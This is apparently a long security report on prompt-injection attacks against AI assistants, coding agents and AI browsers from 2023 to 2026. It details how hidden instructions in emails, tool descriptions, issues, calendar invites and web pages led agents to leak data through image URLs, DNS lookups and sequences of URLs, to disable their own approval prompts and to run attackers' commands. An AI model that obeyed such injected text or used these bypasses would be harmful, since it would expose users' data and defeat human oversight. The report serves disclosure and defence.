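In April 2023 he reported to Microsoft that text on a web page could make Bing Chat leak the page's contents and the conversation through an image, without the user clicking anything. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, Microsoft had fixed this by June, at least partly by allowing images only from a few trusted domains.

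That September he found a way around such a restriction in Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Bard could read a user's documents and display images, but only images from Google's own domains. Anyone can run a small program on one of those domains through a Google service called Apps Script. Rehberger wrote one that recorded whatever arrived in an image's address, then used hidden instructions in a document to make Bard put the user's data in that address. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* reports that Google fixed the leak within a month, apparently by filtering what could go into the address, since the list of domains had not changed. In 2025 Aim applied the same idea to Microsoft's list of allowed domains, using Teams.

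The closest precedent was in Microsoft 365 Copilot itself. In early 2024, Rehberger showed Microsoft an email that made Copilot search for other emails and hide their contents, as invisible characters, in the address of a link. This went further than the attack Ravia describes in one respect, because it made Copilot search for more private data. Microsoft had closed his first report, which covered only the invisible characters, as low severity after a day. By July the full attack no longer worked, and Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying such links, according to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*. That change may well have been the filter that Aim got past a few months later.

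Ravia's narrow claim still holds despite these earlier attacks. Rehberger's attack on Copilot needed a click, as did the data theft that Michael Bargury demonstrated in August 2024. In the Bing Chat case, the user had the hostile page open. In the Bard demonstration, the user brought the hostile document into the chat, and the attacker got only the first 20 words of the conversation. EchoLeak did not require the user to click anything or interact with the attacker's email, and it could reach anything in Copilot's context. This is a large practical improvement for an attacker, who needs no access to the victim beyond the ability to send them an email. Most newspapers called EchoLeak the "first zero-click attack on an AI agent", which is doubtful unless the reader knows which earlier attacks Aim was excluding and why.

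### What did change

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE number and a CVSS score of 9.3, in the critical range. Security teams use these numbers to decide what to deal with first, so a prompt injection in an office assistant appeared in the same lists as flaws in Windows. Sophos' *June Patch Tuesday digs into 67 bugs* included it in a review of Microsoft's monthly patches, although the advisory came out a day after the others. The general business press also covered it, which had rarely happened with Rehberger's reports.

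EchoLeak got a CVE number partly because of a policy change. Cloud companies used to keep quiet about flaws in their services unless customers had to do something about them. In *Toward greater transparency* (June 2024), Microsoft committed to issuing CVE numbers for critical cloud flaws even when customers had nothing to do. Rehberger had reported his Copilot attack months earlier, and his published timeline doesn't mention a CVE number. The difference in treatment therefore doesn't prove that EchoLeak was a new kind of flaw.

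The score is also debatable. The US National Vulnerability Database gave the same flaw 7.5, which is high but not critical. Microsoft assumed the attack could affect systems beyond the vulnerable component and alter some data, but the database's analysts assumed neither.

Microsoft kept issuing CVE numbers for leaks in Copilot. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another from October 2025, also with a score of 9.3 and no known exploitation. EchoLeak was less effective as a lesson for the companies that build assistants. In January 2026 Willison wrote about an attack on Superhuman AI, an email assistant, which leaked a user's mail through an image because its list of trusted domains included one where Google hosts forms that anyone can create. In June 2026 Microsoft disclosed SearchLeak, another flaw in Copilot. Unlike EchoLeak, it needed a click, but SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability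 allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* reports that the stolen data again left in the address of an image, through Microsoft's trusted Bing domain.

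## What went wrong in coding agents and tool connectors?

EchoLeak could only leak data, but an attack on a coding agent can do more, because the agent changes software projects and runs commands, usually on the developer's own computer and with the developer's permissions. An attacker who takes control of the agent may be able to run any program on that computer, which security researchers call remote code execution. Developers also tend to keep server login keys and cloud service passwords in ordinary files.

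Coding agents read a lot of text written by strangers. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* lists downloaded projects, error messages, release notes and web pages among the places where attackers can hide instructions. Even using an agent to check code as a precaution can expose the user to attack. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute had agents from Anthropic and OpenAI analyse untrusted open-source code, a use that companies advertise. They used prompt injection to make the agents run an attacker's commands.

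The main safeguard is often the approval prompt, which asks the developer for permission before the agent does anything consequential. Many of the flaws that researchers published in 2025 and 2026 were ways to bypass it.

### Hidden instructions in a tool's description

MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. A developer adds a "server", a program that offers tools for tasks such as reading Slack messages or searching a database. For each tool, the server supplies a name, a list of inputs and a description in plain language. The agent's software adds the description to the model's input to explain how to use the tool.

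In April 2025 the Zurich firm Invariant Labs pointed out that tool descriptions are another place to put an injection, an attack it called tool poisoning. For its *MCP Security Notification* (2025), the firm built a tool that appeared to add two numbers. The tool's description also told the model to read two files of credentials and pass their contents to the tool in a spare input field. Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent, followed these instructions. It asked the user to approve the call, but even the expanded approval prompt did not show the stolen key.

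A malicious tool can affect what the model does even if the model never uses it. In a second test, Invariant connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious server with a tool description stating that all email had to go to a particular address. Cursor then sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. Invariant calls this shadowing. A server can also change its tool descriptions after the user has approved them, which Invariant calls a rug pull. If an attacker combined the two, the user's log would show only trusted tools.

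Invariant tested only Cursor and gave no success rates, though it said other products were susceptible. The attacker also has to get someone to connect the malicious server. If that server runs on the user's own computer, the attacker's code is already there and could perhaps steal the files without a model's help. Tool poisoning helps the attacker more when the server runs elsewhere, because a remote server cannot read the files directly and needs the agent to send them.

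### A public bug report and a private project

Eight weeks later, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) described an attack that needed no malicious tool. GitHub, where many developers keep their projects, has an official MCP server that lets an agent read and change a user's repositories (project folders). Anyone can report a problem in a public repository by opening an "issue". The attacker opens an issue containing instructions, and the owner later asks the agent to look at the open issues. The agent follows the instructions, collects information from the owner's private repositories and puts it in a pull request, a proposed change to the public repository that anyone can read. In the demonstration, the agent revealed the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and their salary.

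The model was Claude 4 Opus, which was very new at the time and had extensive safety training, but this did not prevent the leak. By default, the Claude Desktop app asked the user to confirm each use of a tool, but Invariant assumed that the user had chosen "always allow", as it said many do. A user who read every request carefully could have stopped the leak, but DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that this becomes burdensome when an agent makes many requests.

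Willison wrote in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that this one server supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta. GitHub had no bug to fix in the server's code. An access token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak, as would Invariant's proposed rule that an agent may use only one repository per session. Both restrictions make the agent less useful to people who work across several projects. Another proposal would show the agent only text from people who already had permission to change the repository. DevClass called this crude because it would also hide many useful contributions from outsiders.

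### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025, Johann Rehberger published details of almost one security flaw a day in AI agents, mostly coding agents. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025) reports that every coding agent he reviewed had such flaws.

Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts. Four concern the code editor Windsurf, and there are three each on Amazon Q Developer, Google's Jules, Amp and Devin. Others cover ChatGPT, Cursor, OpenHands, Manus, Cline and AWS Kiro. Rehberger spent $500 testing Devin, which works on tasks largely unattended. Willison (2025) writes in *The Summer of Johann* that Devin had no protection against injections that ran commands.

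The last post described AgentHopper, the demonstration virus that spread between coding agents through shared projects. Different agents had different flaws, so Rehberger wrote one text with separate instructions for each of four products. He also added an approval step so that the virus would spread only under his control.

A paper on the project, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), reports more than two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities. It describes a recurring pattern, the "AI kill chain", in which an injection reaches the model, the model misuses the user's permissions as a confused deputy, and the software runs the resulting tool call automatically. An approval prompt is supposed to interrupt the last step. The paper attributes the vulnerabilities to designs that rely on the model's output as a security control, some of which require no human approval. It also found too little sandboxing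 (confining a program to certain files and servers).

Some vendors fixed the flaws within days, while others ignored the reports for months or stopped replying. Willison, writing halfway through the month, thought that most of the unfixed flaws could not be fixed without making the product much less useful. The project shows how widespread these flaws were, but Rehberger did not measure how often the attacks would succeed against ordinary users.

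### Copilot could turn off its own approval prompts

GitHub Copilot's agent mode runs inside VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, Rehberger reports that the agent could write files in the open project without the user's approval, and that it saved them to disk immediately. VS Code keeps some of its settings in a file inside the project, and one experimental setting, available in the normal version of the editor, turned off all of Copilot's approval prompts.

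The attack starts with an instruction in something Copilot reads, such as a source file or a web page. Copilot changes the setting, which takes effect immediately, and then runs the attacker's command without asking the user. Rehberger first used the attack to open the calculator, a common harmless test, and then to connect the computer to a control server like the one in his Claude demonstration. The attack also worked with invisible text, but less reliably, partly because models often refused such instructions.

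Copilot's permission to edit the project also let it change its own permissions. Rehberger found the same mistake in Amp and Kiro. He warned that when developers use several agents on one project, one agent could rewrite another's settings in the same way.

He reported the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, on 29 June 2025. Microsoft, which was already tracking the problem, released a fix on 12 August. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and the researcher Ari Marzuk had also reported it, which suggests it was not very hard to find. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, a CISA assessment dated 13 August lists no exploitation.

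The fix was incomplete. Marzuk said in a November post, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, that he had bypassed it and that Microsoft had since fixed the bypass, tracked as CVE-2025-64660. Rehberger had already told Microsoft that other project files could lead to the same result, so protecting a single setting would not have been enough.

### Claude Code could leak a key by looking up a name

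Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the developer before running most commands. In 2025 it had an allowlist of commands that it ran without asking because they seemed harmless. Rehberger found the list in the program's code and asked Claude which entries an attacker could abuse. Claude picked ping, nslookup, host and dig, which look up domain names or test a connection.

These commands use DNS, the system that translates a name such as example.com into a numerical address. A lookup of any name under a domain normally reaches a server that the domain's owner controls, so an attacker who owns a domain can receive data as part of a name. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, injected text makes the agent find a secret key in the project, put it at the front of the attacker's domain name and look up the result. The attacker then reads the key in the server's log. During the attack, Claude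 Code doesn't open a web page or ask for approval.

Claude refused Rehberger's first, direct requests for the key. It also sometimes refused to contact domains well known from security testing, but it accepted a less obvious request that used his own domain. Whether it refused evidently depended on how suspicious the request looked. Rehberger proposed removing the four commands from the list, so that Claude Code would always ask before running them, regardless of how the request looked.

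Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic rated it 7.1 and fixed it by 6 June. GCVE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) attributes it to an "overly broad allowlist". *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), Rehberger's slides for his talks on the project, reports that the same attack worked on Amazon Q Developer and that Amazon fixed it there without issuing a CVE number. Zenity later found another DNS leak, in the sandbox where Claude runs code (Zenity Labs, *It's Always DNS in Claude's Sandbox*).

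Claude Code had a similar problem again in 2026. Its tool for fetching web pages could visit any page on huggingface.co, a site for sharing AI models, without asking for permission. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that anyone can publish files there and that the site counts downloads. An injection could make Claude Code fetch particular files the attacker had published, and the attacker could presumably work out a secret from which download counts had risen. A check for secrets in web addresses would have found nothing, because the requests went to a trusted site and contained no stolen text.

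### Four flaws in Cursor

Cursor had over a million users by January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report that Tenable cites. Researchers published a series of flaws in it that summer and autumn. These four failed in different ways:

| Flaw | What failed | Result | Needs an injection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54132 | Diagrams could load pictures from any address | Data leak | Yes |
| CVE-2025-54135, "CurXecute" | Cursor started new MCP servers before the user approved them | Attacker's commands run | Yes |
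| CVE-2025-54136, "MCPoison" | Approval covered a server's name but not its command | Attacker's commands run | No |
| CVE-2025-59944 | The check on protected files was case-sensitive | Attacker's commands run | Yes |

The first is the familiar image leak through Mermaid, a format for drawing diagrams from text. Aim, the firm that discovered EchoLeak, found the second and described it in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025). Cursor keeps a list of MCP servers in a file, with the command that starts each one. In Aim's example, an attacker posts a message in a public Slack channel, and Cursor reads it through a Slack server that the developer has connected. The message contains instructions that lead the agent to add an entry to the list. Cursor saved the agent's suggested edit and ran the new command immediately, so the developer could not stop it by rejecting the edit.

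The official record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025), describes a narrower flaw than Aim's account does. According to the record, Cursor required approval to change an existing file of this type but not to create one, so the attack worked only in projects that didn't already have such a file. Aim reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers had written a fix by the next day.

*CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes MCPoison, an attack on Cursor that did not involve fooling a model. An attacker who could already change a shared project would add an MCP server with a harmless command, which a colleague would approve. The attacker could then replace the command, and Cursor would run the new one whenever the colleague opened the project. This is much like a rug pull, and Invariant had recommended in April that software check whether an approved tool had changed.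 Since version 1.3, released on 29 July, Cursor asks for approval again after any change, even an added space.

By the autumn, Cursor protected its sensitive files from the agent, but the check only recognised their names in the exact capitalisation. On the many computers that ignore case in file names, the agent could pass the check by changing the capitals in a name, then overwrite the protected file. Cursor fixed this in version 1.7, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025). Its separate command-line agent had the same kind of bug. GCVE's *CVE-2025-61593* (2025) shows that Cursor had written a fix for that bug but not yet released it when the flaw became public on 3 October.

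Cursor also let users set commands to run automatically, except for those on a denylist, which needed permission. SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor* reports that the security firm Backslash found at least four ways around the denylist. A denylist is a weak defence here because there are usually many other ways to write a blocked command.

### GhostApproval and the misleading prompt

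In July 2026 the cloud security firm Wiz disclosed a flaw that affected six coding agents. The flaw involved symbolic links, a decades-old feature of Unix systems. A symbolic link looks like a file but points to another file, possibly in a different folder, so a program that writes to the link changes the other file.

Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes an attack in which a published project contains a file that looks like settings but is really a link. The link points to the list of keys that can be used to log in to a developer's computer. The project's setup instructions include adding a line to the settings file, and that line is the attacker's key. When the developer asks an agent to set up the project, the agent adds the key to the list, and the attacker can then log in without a password.

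The agents followed the link out of the project folder. In a separate failure, the approval prompts in Cursor, Claude Code and Google Antigravity showed the link's name instead of the file it pointed to. In Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified the real target, but the developer saw only a request to edit the project's settings. Augment did not ask for approval. Windsurf and Amazon Q wrote the file first and offered to undo it afterwards, which is too late if the attacker has already logged in.

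Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the report but given no further update when Wiz published. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reported no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

Anthropic rejected the report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to resist. It argued that the user had confirmed they trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz replied that approval means little if the prompt names the wrong file. That seems right, since showing the real destination requires no extra effort from the user. On 7 July Anthropic told Wiz that it had added a warning about such links in version 2.1.32, nine days before receiving the report. But Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected, so the warning may not have covered the attack Wiz tested.

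The question of trusted folders came up again in October. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes flaws that Forever Security found in the web browsers inside five coding tools. In three of them, a click on a file in a malicious project could expose other files on the disk. Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports because the user would first have to trust the project. Forever's Gal Weizman answered that an agent is unusable in a project the user hasn't trusted, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". Anthropic has a reasonable case, because people who run a stranger's code always take some risk, but the case is weaker when someone opens a project to check whether it is safe.

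*Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Cursor could run a project's commands before asking whether the user trusted the project. Cursor fixed this in three days, then closed the report as merely informative.

### Ordinary bugs that became easier to reach

Tool poisoning and the GitHub leak were both caused by prompt injection, for which vendors have no patch. The bugs in Cursor's file check and in the handling of symbolic links are mistakes that programmers have made for decades and know how to fix.

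Rehberger found another bug in an MCP server that Anthropic published for reading and writing files. The server was supposed to stay inside certain folders, but it checked only whether a file's path began with the same characters as an allowed folder's path. If a folder called "work" were allowed, a neighbouring folder called "work-private" would also pass. Elad Beber reported the same bug independently.

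A bug like Cursor's would matter much less in an ordinary editor, because the person choosing which file to write normally owns the computer. An agent may choose the file because of something it read, so a stranger can exploit the bug by writing a web page or a bug report. The attacks on Copilot and Claude Code also started with an injection, but the damage depended on a permissions mistake that engineers could correct. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* classifies the Copilot flaw as command injection, a category much older than language models.

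At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of Check Point presented eleven flaws in software that developers use to build agents, including LangChain and Microsoft's Agent Framework. The flaws were of well-known types, such as faulty checks on file paths. Vaughan (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, concludes that the fault lies in the framework rather than in prompt injection. That is sensible advice about what to fix first, but it doesn't apply to the GitHub leak, where the code worked as intended.

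The security firm Novee presented related work at the same conference. According to Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, Novee attacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their makers' own GitHub projects, where the agents ran automatically with default settings. A stranger could start the attack by opening a single issue. Novee found the weaknesses in the software that manages the models' tools and permissions. Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0, and all three companies made changes.

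Some flaws in coding agents can be exploited without injection. Developers often "pin" a plugin to one reviewed version, identified by a long code. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) describes how the firm AIR got around this in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. None of the four checked that the version it had fetched was the one it had requested. In three of them, an attacker who controlled the plugin could give a different version a name identical to the code, and the agent would install that version instead. GitHub forbids such names, but some other hosts allow them. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so the malicious version could reach people who had already installed the plugin. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the flaw. By 18 September, Microsoft had not released a fix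 for Copilot, and Google had retired Gemini CLI without fixing it.

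## What went wrong in workplace assistants and AI browsers?

Most office workers don't use coding agents, but many have connected an assistant to their mail, calendar and files, or use a browser with a built-in agent. These agents act in accounts the user is already logged in to. EchoLeak made an assistant leak data. After mid-2025, researchers also made assistants store an attacker's instructions for later, operate other websites and build new agents. Most of these attacks used prompt injection. Several also relied on web flaws much older than language models, and one needed no injected text.

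### Data theft through a trusted domain or a calendar

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with a company's customer records. Salesforce also offers Web-to-Lead, a website form that turns an enquiry from the public into a sales record. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the security firm Noma found a way to attack Agentforce through this form, named it ForcedLeak and reported it on 28 July 2025.

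The attacker writes instructions in the form's description field. They have no effect until an employee asks Agentforce about the enquiry, a routine task for a sales team. According to Information Security Buzz, the agent then follows both the employee's instructions and the attacker's, and extracts customer data.

The data still had to leave through a domain that Salesforce trusted. Like Microsoft, Salesforce had a content security policy listing such domains. The registration of one had expired, an old mistake in running websites, so anyone could buy the domain and receive the data that an injected instruction sent there. Noma, quoted by Salesforce Ben, said the lapse created "a trusted exfiltration channel".

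The flaw had a CVSS score of 9.4. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce took back the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents. Both fixes block the route for sending data out, but strangers can still write in the form. Superhuman AI, the email assistant, leaked mail through Google Forms. Renewing domains on time would not have prevented that leak, because Google still ran the trusted domain. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* reports that the attack took text from dozens of emails, including legal and medical ones.

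A flaw in Google's Gemini assistant let attackers steal calendar data without an outside server. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. Liad Eliyahu of Miggo Security, which found the flaw, told The Hacker News (2026) that the instructions lay "dormant" in the invitation. They took effect when the user asked Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini then wrote details of the user's private meetings into a new event and added the attacker to it, as TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* explains.

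Eliyahu said this happened without "any direct user interaction". As with EchoLeak, that is true only in a limited sense, because the user has to ask a question first. Google had mitigated the flaw before Miggo published it on 19 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026).

The Gemini attack relied entirely on prompt injection. A filter on web addresses would not have caught it, because creating events and inviting people to them are normal actions for a calendar assistant. Requiring the user's approval before Gemini shares an event with an outsider would be a more relevant safeguard. Michael Bargury had named calendar invites as a route into Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024, though TechRadar wrote that injection attacks had been limited to email before the Gemini attack.

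### ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and a repair that lasted weeks

ChatGPT can connect to Gmail, Google Drive, GitHub and other services. In June 2025, the security firm Radware found a serious leak through these connections. After OpenAI fixed it, Radware found a way around the fix and made the attack persist and spread.

The first attack, ShadowLeak, targeted Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT reads sources for up to half an hour and writes a report. The user connects Gmail, allows web browsing and asks for research on the day's mail. One email is from the attacker and contains instructions that can be invisible to a person. They tell the agent to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox and open a URL that includes both.

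Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes several failed attempts before the attack worked. Deep Research refused both plain instructions and an email claiming that the user had requested the transfer. Radware eventually found it fairly easy to convince the model that the task was legitimate, but hard to get the agent to open a suspicious address. ChatGPT displayed parts of its reasoning, which helped the researchers work out what was blocking them. In the version that worked, the model encoded the personal details before sending them. Radware thinks the later checks therefore treated the data as a harmless string of characters.

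Radware reports that this version succeeded every time in repeated tests. OpenAI later reproduced the email about a restructuring, which appears to be one of Radware's, and found that it succeeded half the time. The two companies may have tested different variants, since Radware had several.

EchoLeak sent data from the victim's browser, but ShadowLeak sent it from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers and network would not have seen the data leave. OpenAI restricted the addresses from which ChatGPT could display images, but Radware saw no comparable limit on the pages the agent could open.

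Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. Eight days later, Radware reported the follow-up attack to OpenAI.

According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI's fix allowed ChatGPT to open web addresses only as it had received them, with nothing added. Radware got around this by supplying a set of complete addresses that each stood for one character, so no single address contained private text. ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the secret, and the attacker could read the sequence in the server's log. The later Claude Code leak through download counts worked in much the same way.

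This made the theft possible again, and the user again only had to ask ChatGPT for something involving Gmail. To make the attack persist, Radware used ChatGPT's memory, as Johann Rehberger had in 2024. OpenAI had tried to keep memory separate from connected services. After ChatGPT used a connected service, it could not use memory in the same conversation, and it would not open an attacker's address stored in memory. But it could still read its memory first and then use a connected service.

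The persistent attack starts when the user shares a malicious file with ChatGPT. ChatGPT saves an instruction in its memory to read a particular email from the attacker before every answer and follow the instructions in it. The memory contains no forbidden address because the addresses are in the email. A second saved instruction makes ChatGPT record any sensitive information the user mentions. Radware also altered a user's stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice, which a filter on outgoing addresses would not prevent.

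To spread the attack, ChatGPT sends email addresses from the victim's inbox to the attacker's server, which mails the same message to each of them. In the Morris II experiment, by contrast, the assistants copied the hostile text themselves. Radware gives no figures for how far such an attack would spread. TechRadar's headline, *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, overstates the attack, because the attacker can influence what ChatGPT does for the user but does not take over the account.

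OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025, nearly twelve weeks after the report. Radware announced the vulnerability on 8 January 2026, according to TechIntelPro's *Radware Discovers "ZombieAgent" Zero-Click AI Vulnerability in ChatGPT* (2026). ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent were both prompt injection attacks, and OpenAI's first fix had blocked one method of sending data out but left the injection possible.

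### Control of a browser

Under a long-standing browser rule called the same-origin policy, a script on one site normally cannot read another site's pages, so a malicious page cannot read the mail open in another tab. But an AI browser's agent can read and act on every site where the user is logged in. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, treats each website as a separate zone that the browser should keep isolated. An agent that reads instructions on one site and carries them out on another defeats that isolation, even though no script has broken the same-origin policy.

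Perplexity, the AI search company, had Trail of Bits test its Comet browser for this problem before launch. In one test, a web page contained a fake user request authorising the agent to share personal information. A second page used that permission to make the agent collect the user's Gmail messages and send them out. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says in Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) that the work helped the company close such gaps before launch.

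In July 2025 Artem Chaikin of Brave, which makes a competing browser, found another vulnerability in Perplexity's Comet browser. *Agentic Browser Security* (Willison, 2025) explains that when a user asked Comet to summarise a page, Comet gave the model the page's text without separating it from the user's request. In Brave's demonstration, a user asked only for a summary of a Reddit page, but instructions in a comment made Comet fetch a one-time login code from the user's Gmail and post it in the comments, according to Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions*.

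Brave had a commercial interest in a rival's flaws, but Chaikin and Sahib make clear in *Agentic Browser Security* that it was also building its own agent and faced the same problem. Perplexity issued a first fix within two days of the report, and Brave found it incomplete the next day. By 13 August the flaw seemed to be gone. Brave published its findings on 20 August, but further tests showed that the fix was still incomplete, according to Swipe Insight's timeline. In October, Brave hid instructions in a picture, using faint blue text on a yellow background. Text recognition picked up the words and passed them to the model along with the user's question, according to PPC Land.

 

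Zenity notified Perplexity of another flaw in Comet on 22 October 2025, according to Particle.news' *Zenity Labs Details ‘PleaseFix’ Flaws in Agentic Browsers*. Zenity published the attack in March 2026 as PleaseFix, a reference to ClickFix, a fraud in which a fake error message persuades a person to run a harmful command. PleaseFix tricks the agent instead. The attacker sends a calendar invitation, and the user asks Comet to accept it. Hidden text then directs Comet to the attacker's website, which supplies further instructions.

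Zenity demonstrated two outcomes. In one, Comet looked through folders on the user's computer, opened private files and sent their contents out in web addresses. In the other, The Decoder reports, it searched the user's account in the password manager 1Password and sent the passwords to the attacker. The attack could also take over the whole 1Password account. It worked only if 1Password was unlocked, and it exploited no flaw in 1Password itself. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* attributes the problem to Comet's lack of a firm boundary between what the user wants and what a stranger has written.

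Perplexity responded by blocking the agent's access to local files. According to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, Zenity got past the block twice by writing the file's address in a different form, and reported both bypasses. The filter recognised only some forms of an address, a kind of bug that is much older than this kind of injection.

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Zenity extended PleaseFix to five products. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists them as Comet, ChatGPT Atlas, Microsoft Edge, and the Gemini and Claude agents in Chrome. In one demonstration, a comment on X led Atlas to send phishing messages to the victim's WhatsApp contacts. In another, Atlas could not press Amazon's final purchase button, so it asked Amazon's assistant, Rufus, to place the order. An email made Claude share the victim's Google Drive files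 and helped the attacker take over Slack and X accounts. According to Zenity, the attack worked even in the mode in which Claude asks before acting.

SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported that the Atlas and Claude attacks were unpatched. Anthropic had classed the reports it received as "informative", and OpenAI had acknowledged the one about Atlas. The Atlas attack has no easy patch because it uses the browser's main function of reading pages and acting on them across the user's accounts.

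Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension offers nine ready-made tasks, including ones that read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Clicking a certain element on the claude.ai website starts a task, but the extension did not check whether a person or a script had clicked. The Hacker News (2026) reports that any other extension able to run a script on claude.ai could therefore forge the click and start a task.

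The victim must have installed such an extension but doesn't have to do anything else if "Act without asking" is on. In the default mode, the victim still has to approve the task. Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 in the default mode and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on. The attacker can start a task but cannot change its wording, and The Hacker News describes no way for the attacker to get the results, so 9.6 seems too high.

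Manifold's label for the attack, indirect prompt injection, fits poorly because the model receives Anthropic's own text. The fault is a missing check on where a command came from, a problem web developers have dealt with for decades. The same extension had already failed in similar ways. According to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*, the firm Koi found that a malicious page could send the extension prompts as soon as a user loaded it, and Anthropic fixed the flaw in January 2026. In April, LayerX found that the extension trusted anything running on claude.ai, including scripts from other extensions. Anthropic responded to that flaw, ClaudeBleed, by limiting outside callers to the nine tasks.

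Manifold reported the forged click on 21 May 2026. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. The Hacker News unpacked the version released on 7 July and found the faulty code still there. Anthropic had issued no patch by 14 July. Manifold had proposed rejecting clicks made by scripts, which takes one line of code.

### A link that built an agent

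OpenAI's Workspace Agents lets employees create agents by describing them in ordinary language. The user is supposed to choose the agent's tools, decide which actions need approval, test it and publish it. In June 2026 Zenity found a flaw, which it named AgentForger, that let a single link do all of this under the victim's account.

Zenity Labs found that a link to the agent builder could contain instructions. The builder submitted them as soon as the page loaded, before the user could review them. The victim had to click the link while logged in to ChatGPT, and needed access to Workspace Agents and at least one connected service, such as Outlook or Slack. No new permission screen appeared because the victim had already authorised those services.

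In Zenity's demonstration, the builder created an agent, connected it to the victim's accounts and turned off approval for actions in Outlook. It then published the agent and ran it in preview mode, which acts on real accounts despite its name. The builder also set up staggered schedules to run the agent every five minutes. On each run, with no further click from the victim, the agent checked the victim's mailbox for new instructions from the attacker, carried them out and emailed back the results.

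According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, the agent used this access to map the company's staff and projects, and found a board presentation about planned layoffs and a file of employees' pay. It also found a database password in Slack and emailed it to the attacker. Through the victim's Teams account, it sent colleagues a link to a fake login page. These were Zenity's own tests, and TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports no detected abuse.

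The attack exploited cross-site request forgery, an old web flaw in which a site carries out a request from a logged-in user's browser without checking that the user meant to make it. Websites normally prevent this with a secret token or a confirmation step. Training the model to distrust emails and web pages would not have helped, because the model received the attacker's text as the user's own request.

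A second mistake made the forgery much worse, because the instructions that built the agent could also switch off its approval prompts. GitHub Copilot had similarly been able to switch off its own. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), which announced the finding on 23 July, OpenAI received the report on 4 June and fixed the flaw on 8 June by removing the part of the link that carried instructions. Zenity doesn't mention any change to the builder's ability to switch off approval prompts.

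### A warning that came after the code had run

Manus is a general-purpose agent that can run code on a server and connect to a user's Gmail. In August 2025, Rehberger showed that a prompt injection could make it expose its internal code editor to the internet and give an attacker the password. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* notes that the tool Manus used to expose the editor required no human approval.

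In 2026 Salt Labs reported a flaw in Manus that let an attack begin with a single email. Manus had a safeguard that detected hostile instructions and warned the user, and it caught the researchers' first attempt. But Manus's response suggested that it had begun following the email before the safeguard triggered, so the researchers wondered what would happen if the safeguard did not detect the instructions in time.

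After other disguises failed, an email to Manus hid a harmless piece of JavaScript in an obscure notation that uses very few different characters. Manus ran the code on the server while trying to decode it, then warned the user about the email, as TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports. The user only had to have Manus read the message.

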